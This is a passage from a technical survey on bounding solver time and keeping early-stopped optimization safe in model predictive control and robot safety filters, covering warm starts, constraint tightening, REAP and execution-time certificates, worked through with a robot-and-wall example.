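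| 10 | 5 ms | 1 cm | 6.0 cm | 7.0 cm |
| 20 | 10 ms | 2 cm | 0.6 cm | 2.6 cm |
| 40 | 20 ms | 4 cm | under 0.01 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 100 | 50 ms | 10 cm | 0 | 10 cm |

The best choice is about 21 iterations. Fewer leave the solution too rough, and more delay the action for accuracy the robot can't use. If poor scaling slows the solver so that each iteration removes only 2% of the violation, the best choice becomes about 123 iterations and the total rises to 17 cm. Rescaling the constraints therefore helps far more than tuning the period.

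The period can also be shorter than the slowest solve. *Real-Time scheduling* notes that allowing some deadline misses can improve a controller's performance. Suppose a solve normally takes 5 ms but sometimes takes 20 ms. With a 20 ms period, no deadline is ever missed, but an action can be 40 ms old, and the robot travels 4 cm in that time. With a 5 ms period, a slow solve misses three deadlines, but if the next solve is always fast, no action is ever more than 25 ms old, and the distance falls to 2.5 cm. Two slow solves in a row would bring the maximum age back to 40 ms, so the shorter period is better only if the engineer can bound both how long slow solves take and how often they occur.

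## What does starting from the previous solution buy, and when does it fail?

So far, the solver in the wall example has started from zero multipliers in every period. Starting from a fixed default point like this is called a *cold start*. Most controllers instead use a *warm start*, which begins each solve from the previous solution.

Starting from the previous solution (a warm start) can save many iterations. For the robot at h = 0.1 m, the dual gradient method that removes 20% of the violation per iteration needs 30 iterations from a cold start to bring the residual below 0.001 m/s. In one 10 ms period the robot moves 2 mm and its limit falls by 0.004 m/s, so a warm start begins with a residual of at most about 0.005 m/s and needs at most 8 iterations.

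### What the solver carries over

A dual gradient method starts from its previous multipliers, a primal method from the previous action or plan, and an active-set method from its previous working set. These are useful starting points because the machine moves little in one period, so the next problem is nearly the same.

Nurkanović, Pozharskiy and Diehl (2026), in *Real-Time Algorithms for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, restate the classical theorem behind starting from the previous solution. It assumes that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent and that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction those constraints allow. For small changes in the state, the solution then moves by at most a constant times the change. Constraints with positive multipliers stay active, and inactive ones stay inactive. How small the change has to be depends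 on the sizes of the multipliers and on the slack in the inactive constraints.

Active-set methods benefit most directly. In the earlier corner example, a cold-started dual solver added the two walls one at a time. If it starts with both walls in the working set, it finds the answer by solving one linear system. If the policy now outputs only 0.1 m/s towards the second wall, that wall's multiplier is negative, so the solver drops the constraint and solves once more.

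Interior-point methods gain less from starting at the previous solution because it lies almost on the boundary of the feasible set. At h = 0.1 m and μ = 0.001, the robot's solver ends at 0.199 m/s. One period later the limit is 0.196 m/s, so the old solution violates the constraint and a feasible-start method cannot use it. The solver could start from its earlier answer for μ = 0.01, which was 0.188 m/s, but it would then have to repeat the last reductions of μ. *Iteration Complexity of an Infeasible Interior Point Methods for Seconder-order Cone Programming* (2022) analyses starting from a mixture of the old solution and the cold starting point, which improves the worst-case bound on the number of iterations only under certain conditions.

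Starting from the previous solution is not always best for safety. In one of Chen and colleagues' MPC problems, the solver reached an acceptable plan sooner when it started from a neural network's guess than when it started from the previous solution. The previous solution was the faster start only when the solver had to certify that the plan's cost was near the optimum.

### The shifted plan

For MPC, the obvious warm start is the *shifted plan*, which drops the first action of the previous plan, since the machine has already carried it out, and adds a known safe action at the end. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) gives the standard proof that this plan is feasible.

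Suppose the present plan has actions u(0), …, u(N − 1) and states x(0), …, x(N), with x(N) in the terminal set. The terminal set lies within the state limits, and from each of its states some allowed action keeps the machine in the set. After the controller applies u(0):

1. The machine is at x(1), because the model is exact. The shifted plan starts there.
2. The actions u(1), …, u(N − 1) and the states they lead to were within their limits in the old plan, so they still are.
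3. The last of these states, x(N), is in the terminal set, so there is an allowed action that keeps the machine in the set. Adding it completes the plan.

The new plan therefore meets every constraint. The same argument applies in the next period, so one feasible plan at the start is enough for recursive feasibility. Fink notes that a terminal set can be as small as a single resting point, but a small set leaves fewer starting states from which a plan exists.

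The robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² has a period of 0.1 s and plans five actions, which must end at a standstill. It is 13 cm from the wall, moving at 0.4 m/s. One feasible plan is to coast for one period (4 cm) and brake for four (8 cm), stopping 1 cm from the wall. One period later, the shifted plan is to brake for four periods and then stay still for one, which also stops the robot 1 cm from the wall.

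Each assumption in the proof can fail:

- **Disturbances.** If a push raises the speed to 0.45 m/s after the robot has coasted, it needs 10.1 cm to stop and has 9 cm. No plan is feasible.
- **A moved obstacle.** If the wall moves 2 cm closer just before the robot coasts, the old plan ends in a collision, but a new solve can still find a safe plan, which is to brake at once. If the wall moves just after the robot has coasted, no safe plan is left.
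- **A changed reference.** A new proposal from the policy changes only the cost of a safety filter, so the shifted plan stays feasible. But if the terminal set is a single resting point at the target, moving the target leaves the old plan ending in the wrong place.

Planning with stricter constraints can account for disturbances of a known size. The proof also assumes that the old plan was feasible, so a plan from a solver that was stopped early may carry its constraint violations into the next period.

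When the assumptions hold, a primal active-set solver can start from the shifted plan, skip Phase I, and stop at any time with a feasible plan. Dual and splitting methods do not get these benefits from a feasible start.

### One Newton-type step per period

Nonlinear MPC problems usually take several rounds to solve. *Sequential quadratic programming* (SQP) linearizes the equations of motion and the constraints around the current plan, solves a QP for a correction, and repeats. The *real-time iteration* (RTI) scheme does only one round per period, applies the first action of the corrected plan, and starts the next period from that plan. According to *A Lyapunov Function for the Combined System-Optimizer Dynamics* (2020), the solver can track the optimum this way and eventually converge to it as the machine settles.

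The controller can shorten the delay by linearizing around the old plan before the new measurement arrives. It then inserts the measured state, solves the QP and sends the action. Because the initial state is still an explicit constraint in the QP, the correction accounts for the machine's actual state. *Reinforcement Learning Based on Real-Time Iteration NMPC* (2020) describes this as a predictor and a corrector in one step, and the method works if disturbances are not excessively large.

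Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, tested RTI on a simulated car changing lanes at 30 m/s in gusty wind. The car's path was nearly indistinguishable from its path with a full solve in every period, and RTI's average computing time was about a tenth of the full solve's.

But RTI enforces linearized constraints, and an action can satisfy these while violating the real ones. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a robot controller takes one Newton step per period without checking the step length. It therefore checks the state limits and obstacle constraints after each step, and keeps the previous solution if the new one fails. It does not check another constraint, a safe set represented by a neural network, because requiring exact satisfaction caused many unnecessary emergency stops.

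### The race between the solver and the machine

With one step per period the solver never catches up while the machine is moving, because each new state changes the problem. Liao-McPherson and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let e be the distance between the solver's answer and the exact solution, and Δx the change in the state over one period. For a solver whose error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration,

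e(next) ≤ a(e + bΔx).

Here a is the fraction of the error left after one period's iterations, and b is the rate at which the exact solution changes with the state. The machine's motion adds error, the solver removes some of it, and the remaining error affects the next motion.

In the wall example a = 0.8 for one iteration of the 20% method, b = 2 and Δx = 0.01u. When the constraint is active, the inequality becomes an equality, and the robot's motion follows from

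h(next) = 0.98h − 0.01e and e(next) = a(e + 0.02u), with u = 2h + e.

The table shows what happens to a robot that passes h = 0.5 m at 1 m/s.

| Violation removed per iteration | Start | Iterations per period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | cold | 5 | hits the wall at 0.33 m/s |
| 20% | cold | 20 | hits the wall at 0.012 m/s |
| 20% | warm | 1 | never touches the wall |
| 2% | cold | 100 | hits the wall at 0.13 m/s |
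| 2% | warm | 1 | hits the wall at 0.54 m/s |
| 2% | warm | 4 | never touches the wall |

One warm-started iteration of the 20% method does better than 20 cold-started ones. The robot still exceeds its speed limit in every period, by about 10% near the wall, because the limit keeps falling. But unlike with a cold start, the excess shrinks in proportion to the robot's distance from the wall, so the robot does not collide with it.

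Two recent papers turn this race into a condition on the control period. Chen, Bullo and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Sampled-data Systems*, assume that the exact controller, running continuously, would make any two trajectories converge exponentially. They prove that for every number of iterations n, even n = 1, there is a period T(n) below which the real loop is exponentially stable. Their formula uses only bounds on how fast the machine and the solver respond to changes. For the robot within half a metre of the wall, it gives

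T(n) = (1 − A) / (2(1 + A)),

where A is the fraction of the violation left after n iterations. For one iteration of the 20% method, this is 56 ms. More iterations allow a longer period, but never more than 0.5 s, because even an exact solution goes out of date.

They also simulated the controller pushing a mass towards a target. With one gradient step per period, the loop was stable at a period of 0.1 s but unstable when the period was long enough.

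*Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) also proves recursive feasibility. It treats the solver as a fast system and the machine as a slow one. A shorter period makes the machine move less between solver updates, while the solver's progress per update stays the same. If the period is short enough, a combined measure of the machine's distance from its target and the solver's error decreases in every period. The machine therefore never leaves the set of states from which a feasible plan exists. The scheme also allows for computing time by taking each action from the previous period's update.

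The proof requires that the solver converge from any starting point and that the exact solution change at a bounded rate as the state changes. The combined measure must also be small at the start, so the first plan has to be fairly accurate. The theorem shows that a short enough period exists but does not give a value an engineer could use directly.

Instead of shortening the period, a designer can ensure stability by running more iterations, rescaling the problem, changing the cost or shortening the planning horizon, as Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues (2020) show in *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control*.

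### Stability does not prevent a collision

As with missed deadlines, a stable loop can still hit the wall. In the fifth row of the table, for example, the robot would drive 15 cm past the wall if it were only a line on the floor, then turn back and eventually settle on the line.

A period can be short enough to pass the stability test but still too long for safety. With one iteration of the 20% method, the formula guarantees stability for periods up to 56 ms, but the robot avoids the wall only for periods up to 28 ms. At 50 ms, it hits the wall at 0.17 m/s.

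Much of the theory for one-step schemes leaves out the constraints a safety filter needs. Liao-McPherson and colleagues note that earlier formal guarantees for RTI did not cover inequality constraints. *Stability Analysis of Real-Time Methods for Equality Constrained NMPC* (2019) strengthens those results but still covers only equality constraints. Chen, Bullo and Dall'Anese treat problems that either have no state limits or penalize exceeding them, and leave hard constraints to future work. When they raised the penalty in simulation to imitate a hard limit, the convergence their theorem assumes no longer held everywhere.

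Liao-McPherson and colleagues do include inequality constraints. They prove that some number of iterations per period ensures stability, and that a number at least as large keeps the machine within its constraints. The second guarantee requires small disturbances and an accurate first guess. In their simulation, two SQP iterations per period were enough for the car to meet its 7° yaw angle limit exactly, despite the wind. They warn that the theorems' iteration numbers are likely too conservative for certifying a real controller.

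### Sudden changes and the worst case

The inequality for the solver's error holds only while e + bΔx is smaller than the solver's convergence radius, the distance from the solution within which it reliably converges. A sudden change can push the solver outside this radius. Even a solver that converges from any starting point, like the dual gradient method, may then need more time than is available.

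Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s in open space, so its multiplier is zero, and an obstacle appears 3 cm ahead. The old solution is no better than a cold start. With one 20% iteration per period, the robot hits the obstacle after 58 ms, at 0.28 m/s. An exact solver would have cut the robot's speed to 0.06 m/s at once and avoided the collision. One iteration per period is safe only if the obstacle appears at least 4.5 cm away.

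A warm start can be worse than a cold one. Suppose the robot is at h = 0.1 m with a multiplier of 0.8 when the policy suddenly commands it to reverse at 1 m/s. The correct multiplier is now zero, which is where a cold start begins. After one iteration, the warm-started solver's multiplier is still 0.4, so the robot reverses at 1.4 m/s, which could be dangerous if there is something behind it.

In nonconvex problems, starting from the old plan can also keep the solver from finding a better one. A local method such as SQP follows one branch of solutions, and the starting plan determines which. If that plan passes an obstacle on the left and the gap there closes, the solver may keep adjusting the left-hand plan even though the way on the right is open.

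Contact causes a similar problem. When a robot's hand touches an object, for example, the equations of motion switch, and the optimal plan jumps instead of changing gradually. Nurkanović and colleagues show that the single QP in a standard real-time scheme typically becomes infeasible when the machine has to switch. They replace it with a QP that includes the choice between contact and no contact, which can find the new sequence of contacts but is harder to solve in each period.

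Warm starting lowers the average solving time much more reliably than the worst-case time. In the wall example, a solver that runs until the residual is below 0.001 m/s needs at most 8 iterations in an ordinary period near the wall, but about 30 when an obstacle suddenly appears. If the period allows only 10, the solver misses its deadline when the obstacle appears, which is when the action matters most. For active-set methods, *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (2020) notes that warm starts often reduce the number of iterations, although the worst-case number can still grow exponentially with problem size.

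Liao-McPherson and colleagues report both kinds of time for their simulated car, which had a control period of 0.04 s.

| | Average | Worst case | Worst case ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTI | 0.067 s | 0.75 s | 11 |
| Full solve | 0.65 s | 3.2 s | 5 |

RTI cut the average computation time by a factor of ten but the worst case by only about four. Even its average was longer than the control period, so this implementation could not have controlled a real car. It ran in MATLAB on a 2015 laptop, and faster code would shorten all four computation times. But the code would have to be 19 times faster for RTI's worst case to fit into the control period, while a factor of two would be enough for its average.

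Many papers report only the average solving time. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) reports an average of 20 ms for computing control policies for complex robots on a graphics card. The controller also ran at 50 Hz on a real four-legged robot, which crossed an obstacle field without a collision. A rate of 50 Hz leaves 20 ms per period, so if the average applies to that robot, some solves probably took longer than the period. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an average is not enough, because solves occasionally overrun. It adds that fixing the number of iterations, as RTI does, doesn't ensure an adequate solution. An engineer who measures solving times should therefore test with sudden obstacles and abrupt changes in the policy's proposals,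 and record the residual as well as the time.

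## Can the layer be built so that stopping early is still safe?

Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed in 1999 that MPC still works with a suboptimal plan, as long as the plan is feasible and its objective value is no higher than that of the shifted plan, which is the previous plan moved forward by one period. This is called *suboptimal MPC*. The controller can stop its solver at any time because it can always use the shifted plan.

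### Why a feasible plan is enough

Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, give the argument in full. The cost V of a plan is the sum of a stage cost ℓ(x, u) for each period and a terminal cost V_f for the last state. Both costs are zero at the target. The argument assumes that

- the model is exact, and the model and the costs are continuous;
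- ℓ grows at least as fast as some power of the distance from the target;
- from every state in the terminal set, some allowed action keeps the machine in the set and lowers V_f by at least the ℓ of that period.

Now compare the shifted plan with the old one.

1. Dropping the first action, which the machine has already carried out, removes ℓ(x(0), u(0)) from the cost.
2. The new action at the end adds one more ℓ but lowers V_f by at least as much.
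3. The shifted plan therefore costs at least ℓ(x(0), u(0)) less than the old plan, and the solver may only return a plan that costs no more than the shifted one.

V falls by at least ℓ in every period but cannot be negative, so ℓ shrinks to zero and the machine approaches its target.

The braking robot from the previous section coasts for one period and then brakes for four to stop 1 cm from the wall. If the cost counts only the squared distance from that resting point, in square centimetres, the plan costs 144 + 64 + 20.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 232.5. One period later, the shifted plan costs 88.5. The controller can accept any feasible plan that costs 88.5 or less, and if the solver finds none in time, the robot continues with the old plan.

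Pannocchia and colleagues also require that, close to the target, a plan's objective value be no greater than V_f at the current state. Without this condition, a machine already at its target could follow a plan that moves it away and back again.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, write the method as an algorithm that returns either an improved plan or the shifted plan. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same shifted plan to prove stability when the solver has not reached the minimum.

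Both older papers also prove that the system remains stable under small disturbances and measurement errors. But a stable system can still violate its state limits. Allan and colleagues point out that no controller can guarantee hard limits on the state of a disturbed system, so they replace those limits with penalties. Pannocchia and colleagues keep the limits but leave the controller to resolve any infeasibility while it runs.

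### What carries over to a safety filter

A safety filter has no target, and its objective function can change completely whenever the policy's proposal changes, so the stability argument does not apply. But safety depends only on feasibility, and the shifted plan stays feasible whatever the policy proposes. The filter can therefore use the same rule without comparing objective values, keeping the shifted plan until the solver returns another plan that passes a check of every constraint.

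The rule works well with a primal solver. If a filter always stopped a dual or splitting solver early, it might never get a new feasible plan. It would then follow the old plan to its end and stay in the terminal set, keeping the machine safe but ignoring the policy.

Blending the solver's plan with a safe fallback can help when the solver stops early. In *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*, Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues stabilize a linear system by combining the plan of any suboptimal controller with the shifted plan. With linear constraints, a similar blend can restore feasibility. At h = 0.1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s, but five dual gradient iterations give 0.462 m/s. Standing still is safe, and mixing 43% of the solver's answer with 57% of standing still gives 0.2 m/s, which is the exact solution.

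The result is usually worse with many constraints, because the most violated constraint limits the whole mixture. If the safe plan is at the limit of a constraint that the solver's plan violates, the filter can't mix in any of the solver's plan.

### Constraint tightening

Constraint tightening lets the designer use a solver that approaches the limit from outside. The layer solves a problem with stricter constraints, so that an answer that violates them slightly still satisfies the real ones. If K iterations leave a residual of at most d, the designer replaces Au ≤ b with

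Au ≤ b − d,

subtracting d from every row.

For the robot, the constraint becomes u ≤ 2h − d. Suppose the solver runs 20 dual gradient iterations from zero multipliers in every period. These leave a fraction e = 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115 of the gap between the proposed 1 m/s and the tightened limit, so

u = 2h − d + e(1 − 2h + d).

The gap is largest at the wall. For the speed to be zero there, d must be e/(1 − e), or about 0.012 m/s. With this margin the formula simplifies to

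u = (1 − e)2h.

The robot approaches the wall 1.2% more slowly than it would with an exact solver and never touches the wall. Without the margin, it hit the wall at 1.2 cm/s with the same 20 iterations. If the solver returned the exact solution of the tightened problem, the robot would stop where 2h = d, about 6 mm from the wall, which is the largest gap the margin can cause.

*Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) applies constraint tightening to model predictive control (MPC). The solver's answer may be suboptimal and may violate the tightened constraints, but the solver must be able to estimate how far the answer is from being optimal and feasible. Tightening then ensures that the answer satisfies the real constraints.

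Tightening a constraint to leave a margin for solver error works only for inequalities. The equations of motion are equalities, so even a small error in either direction makes the plan wrong. Designers usually avoid this by letting the solver choose only the actions and computing the states from them. The equations of motion then hold automatically, and any error shows up in the limits on the states, where a margin can absorb it.

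### When the margin is too large

Suppose the robot has a wall behind it as well, at distance h₂, and may drive in either direction. The tightened constraints are

−(2h₂ − d) ≤ u ≤ 2h − d.

A speed can satisfy both constraints only if h + h₂ ≥ d. With 20 iterations, the robot needs at least 1.2 cm of free space in total. With 5 iterations, d is 0.49 m/s and the robot needs at least 49 cm. In a tighter space, the layer has no feasible action, even though standing still is safe.

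The same thing happens with a single wall if the robot cannot reverse. When the robot is closer than d/2 to the wall, it can only satisfy the tightened constraint with a negative speed. A robot that starts farther away never gets that close, but if someone sets it down 3 mm from the wall, the problem is infeasible.

The margin also works only if d covers every state and every proposal. The value of 0.012 m/s assumes that the policy never proposes more than 1 m/s. If it can propose 10 m/s, the margin has to be ten times larger, and the robot may stop 6 cm from the wall. Clipping the proposal to a known range before it reaches the layer avoids the need for this larger margin. Poor scaling increases the margin far more. If each iteration removes only 2% of the violation, 20 iterations require a margin of 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and the robot may stop a metre from the wall.

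Warm starts make d smaller on average but harder to bound, because the residual then depends on earlier periods and jumps when an obstacle suddenly appears.

*Prescribed Performance Convex Optimization with Nonlinear Inequality Constraints* (Gkesoulis, Psillakis and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer choose d instead of measuring it. For each constraint, the designer sets an upper bound on the violation that shrinks over time. The solver follows a differential equation whose correction grows without limit as the violation nears this bound, so a violation that starts below the bound stays below it.

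The method can also guarantee a solution within a chosen distance of the exact one by a chosen deadline, given a known lower bound on the curvature of the cost and a known point strictly inside the constraints. A barrier-function safety filter often has both. The cost ½‖u − v‖² has a curvature of exactly 1, and for a robot away from the wall, standing still is strictly feasible. But the deadline is measured in the time variable of the differential equation, not computing time. A computer has to solve the equation in small steps, and the theorems do not establish how many steps it needs or whether the bounds still hold.

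### How REAP keeps every iterate feasible

*Robust-to-early-termination MPC* (REAP) does not need d, because its path to the solution stays within the original constraints. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a continuous-time method. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) adapted it to the discrete steps of a computer.

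The method applies to linear models. Here **u** is the whole plan of actions, J(**u**) is its cost, and each gᵢ(**u**) ≤ 0 is a linear constraint on it. REAP works as follows in every period.

1. **Tighten the constraints.** Each one becomes gᵢ(**u**) ≤ −1/β. A larger β gives a thinner margin.
2. **Form a modified barrier function.** With a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint, it simplifies to J(**u**) − Σ λᵢ log(−βgᵢ(**u**)). The logarithm is zero at the tightened limit and falls without bound towards the original limit.
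3. **Start from a feasible plan**, normally the shifted one.
4. **Follow the primal-dual flow.** The plan moves downhill on this function while the multipliers move uphill, never going below zero. A number σ sets the speed of both.
5. **Stop when time runs out** and use the current plan.

The barrier term pushes the plan inwards with a force proportional to λᵢ/|gᵢ|. Between the tightened and the original limit, the logarithm is negative, which makes the multiplier λᵢ grow. λᵢ therefore becomes positive before a path reaches the original limit, and the force then grows without bound as the path approaches it, so the controller can stop at any point.

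For the robot at h = 0.1 m with β = 50, the original limit is 0.2 m/s and the tightened one is 0.18 m/s. Starting from u = 0 and λ = 0, the speed rises towards the proposed 1 m/s, and λ begins to grow only once the speed passes 0.18 m/s. The speed peaks at about 0.19 m/s, then falls back to 0.18 m/s and settles there. The path therefore briefly exceeds the tightened limit, although Amiri and Hosseinzadeh write that the continuous path stays inside the tightened constraints. It is still safe because safety requires only the original constraints, and the speed never reaches 0.2 m/s.

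A feasible-start interior-point method also stays inside the limits, but REAP's steps take less computation because they use only gradients and solve no linear system. REAP also differs from earlier "anytime" MPC schemes with relaxed barriers, which, according to Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, ensure stability after very few iterations but do not in general ensure that the constraints hold.

### Why discrete steps break the property

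A computer follows the flow in finite steps, each in the direction computed at its starting point, which does not account for how the push would have grown along the way. For the robot at u = 0 and λ = 0, the direction is 1. If σ times the time step is 0.25, one step takes the speed to 0.25 m/s, which is above the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

Very small steps avoid this, but the solver then barely moves before its time runs out. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh instead choose σ afresh for each step:

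1. Measure the distance from the current plan to each constraint boundary, less a tiny safety distance.
2. For each constraint, compute the largest σ for which the step is no longer than that distance.
3. Compute the largest σ that keeps every multiplier positive.
4. Use the smallest of these values.

A step no longer than the distance to the nearest boundary cannot cross any boundary, so the solver takes shorter steps when the plan is closer to one.

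The published formula for σ also divides by the length of the constraint's row of coefficients, which makes it unsafe for rows shorter than 1. For example, writing the robot's limit as 0.1u ≤ 0.02 changes nothing physically, but the formula would then permit a step of 2 m/s from u = 0, ten times the distance to the limit. Dividing every row by its length before the solver starts removes the problem.

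The solver can also get stuck. If the plan is exactly at the safety distance from a constraint, the largest permitted step is zero and the plan stops changing for the rest of the period. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh expect the shifted plan to free the solver in the next period. That may take longer if the action at its limit comes late in the plan, because the fifth action, for example, becomes the fourth after the shift and is just as close to its limit. Getting stuck reduces performance but not safety, since the plan remains feasible.

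The proof that the discrete version converges is weaker than the proof of feasibility. It assumes that a gradient computed before a step still points the right way after it. This is false if the step overshoots the best plan, and the rule permits very long steps when every limit is far away. REAP partly protects the controller by checking whether the solver has converged and falling back on the shifted plan if it has not.

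### Tests on a drone

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh tested the method on a model of a small commercial drone, the Parrot Bebop 2, using a control period of 0.2 s and plans of ten actions. The drone had to reach a height of 1.5 m while keeping its three control inputs within limits. They simulated 1,000 random starting positions, up to half a metre from the target along each axis, with five ways of choosing σ.

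| σ | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% |
| 0.005 | 48.9% |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0% |
| Adaptive | 0% |

Even a hundredfold reduction from 0.5 left violations in about half the tests. The tiny fixed value caused none, but only because the solver hardly moved. The drone then flew on the simple control law that REAP uses to extend the shifted plan, and its commands were not smooth. In another simulation, with a target height of 1.9 m and a ceiling at 1.95 m, the adaptive version kept the inputs and the position within their limits. When the solver had only half the control period, performance was less than 0.3% worse than with the optimal plan.

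They also flew the real drone, which satisfied its constraints throughout. The number of solver steps varied with the time available and averaged 37 per period. The value of σ ranged from 0 to about 63 with a mean of 0.24, so no single fixed value would have suited the whole flight.

The flight shows that the method runs in real time on a desktop PC with a fast Intel i9 processor, but not that it would on a small computer. A ten-camera motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The constraints were also fixed limits known in advance. A moving obstacle can make the shifted plan infeasible, which leaves REAP without a safe starting point.

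*REAP-T* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025), a MATLAB toolbox for the method, requires the target to lie strictly inside the constraints, since the tightened problem excludes points on the boundary. The designer can describe the terminal set with many linear constraints or with fewer quadratic ones. The quadratic description leaves time for more solver steps, but it is more conservative and often needs a longer plan. The toolbox applies each action one period after the measurement, so the delay is constant.

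### ROTEC and shared processors

Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues (2022) developed the approach in *ROTEC* for safety-critical controllers that share one processor. Designers usually reserve enough time for the slowest possible run of every task. In the paper's example, a solve can take up to 2 seconds and the other tasks use 20% of the processor, so the control period must be at least 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 seconds, even if most solves are much faster. A solver that can stop at any time removes this restriction.

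ROTEC applies the primal-dual flow to a *command governor*, which changes the target of an existing controller instead of its action. If the requested target would lead to a constraint violation, the governor substitutes the closest acceptable one. The main example is a simulation of a vehicle that must not roll over. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues prove that stopping early is safe in continuous time. The property also held in their discrete simulations with small steps, but they left the proof for discrete steps to later work.

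### A governor that makes the problem easier

When the target of an MPC controller jumps, the previous solution is a poor start and the solver needs many iterations. van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor*, move the target gradually instead:

new target = old target + κ × (desired target − old target), with κ between 0 and 1.

In each period the governor sets κ to the largest value for which the warm start is predicted to be close enough to the new solution, and sets the margin Σ by which to tighten the constraints. The solver, a splitting method called ADMM, runs until both its residual and a bound on its distance from the exact solution are below Σ. At that point the plan satisfies the original constraints.

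The governor bounds the distance using the difference between recent iterates. That difference alone is a poor stopping test, so the governor multiplies it by 1/(1/γ − 1), where γ is the solver's convergence rate. In the paper's example, γ is 0.999, so the factor is 999.

For linear models, van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky prove that the problem stays feasible and that the target eventually reaches the desired one. The proof needs several constants, such as the maximum rate at which the exact solution changes with the state. These can be computed from an explicit formula for the solution or estimated from samples, as in the paper's example. A sampled maximum can be too low, in which case the theorem's conditions may not hold.

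The example is a simulated mass that must approach a position limit. Each of the three controllers runs its solver with no time limit.

| Controller | Average iterations | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation governor | 311 | 6.10 s |
| Exact solves, original target | 550 | 7.64 s |
| Exact solves, the governor's targets | 1,380 | 19.14 s |

Compared with exact solves for the original target, the governor cut iterations by 43% but total time by only 20%, because its own calculations take time. The mass followed almost the same path as it did with exact solves for the same gradual targets.

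The governor makes long solves less likely but does not make it safe to interrupt one. If ADMM runs out of time before its residual is below Σ, the guarantee does not cover the result. While the target stays constant, Σ shrinks and the solver needs more and more iterations. In the example, the target changed often enough to prevent this.

A safety filter could use the same idea by limiting how fast the nominal action may change. This would help when a policy suddenly reverses its proposed action, but not when an obstacle suddenly appears, because a governor has no control over the obstacle.

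### Margins that grow along the plan

In *Parallel MPC for Linear Systems with State and Input Constraints*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022) stop the solver after a fixed number of iterations. The solver splits the plan into one small problem per period, solves these in parallel, then adjusts the solutions to form one trajectory.

Their margins are zero for the present state and grow along the plan. Suppose a known linear feedback shrinks any deviation by a factor q < 1 in each period. Step k of the plan then gets a margin of

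(1 − qᵏ) × the full margin.

With q = 0.8, the margins for successive steps are 0, 20%, 36% and 49% of the full margin. One period later, step k + 1 of the old plan becomes step k of the new one and needs a smaller margin, which frees up qᵏ(1 − q) of the full margin. If the truncated solve put the machine off course by at most 1 − q of the full margin, the feedback reduces that deviation to at most qᵏ(1 − q) of the full margin by step k. The freed space is exactly enough for the largest such deviation, so the next problem is feasible too.

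The solver must therefore be accurate enough to keep the machine within that first deviation. Shi and colleagues prove that this takes at most

log_κ[(1 − q)r / ((1 + κ)σΔ)] − 1

iterations, rounded up. Here κ < 1 is the solver's convergence factor, r sets the size of the margin, σ is a constant of the model and the cost, and Δ measures how far the solver's starting guess is from the exact solution. A wider margin reduces the number of iterations, but not by much. With κ = 0.8, doubling r saves about three.

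The simulated system was 60 carts joined by springs, with 120 state variables. The plan covered 100 periods and had 18,120 unknowns, and an exact solve took more than 10 seconds. One iteration of the parallel solver took about 1 ms. After 25 iterations, performance was 0.1% worse than with exact MPC. Adding the margins worsened performance by less than 0.1%. But the solver also kept the carts within their limits without any margins, so the test doesn't show that the margins were necessary.

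REAP, the governor and the parallel solver all assume an accurate linear model, but they place different demands on the designer.

| | REAP | Computation governor | Parallel MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the solver stops | when time runs out | when its error is below the margin | after a fixed number of iterations |
| What the designer must supply | a feasible first plan | the solver's convergence rate and bounds on how the solution changes | the convergence factor and a bound on Δ |
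| What holds if it stops sooner | every constraint on the plan | nothing guaranteed | the limits on the action and on the next state |

The entry for parallel MPC is based on the small problem for the first period, which exactly enforces the limits on the present action and the next state. Stopping after one iteration therefore keeps both within their limits, but it may leave the machine in a state from which no feasible plan exists.

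REAP is probably the best fit of the three for a learned safety filter with fixed constraints, because it needs no bound on the solver's error. However, its convergence theory assumes a cost that curves upwards in every action of the plan. A predictive safety filter penalizes only the first action, so the designer would have to add a small penalty on the rest. The parallel solver suits much larger systems, but the controller cannot calculate Δ without knowing the exact solution. The designer therefore has to bound Δ for every state the machine may reach, and needs an execution-time certificate to turn that bound into a guaranteed computing time.

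## Can the solving time be bounded before deployment?

Designers can bound the solving time in advance for several kinds of solver, but the guaranteed time is often several times longer than a typical solve. An *execution-time certificate* is a proof, made before deployment, that the solver reaches a stated accuracy within a known amount of computation. A designer can then choose a control period long enough for every solve and a constraint margin large enough to cover the remaining error.

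### Four kinds of limit

| What the designer has | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration cap | the solver stops | how accurate the answer is |
| Iteration bound | the answer reaches a stated accuracy within N iterations | how long an iteration takes |
| Operation count | how much arithmetic the longest solve needs | memory access, interruptions, changes in processor speed |
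| Worst-case execution time | the longest time that one program takes on one processor | any other program, processor or set of problems |

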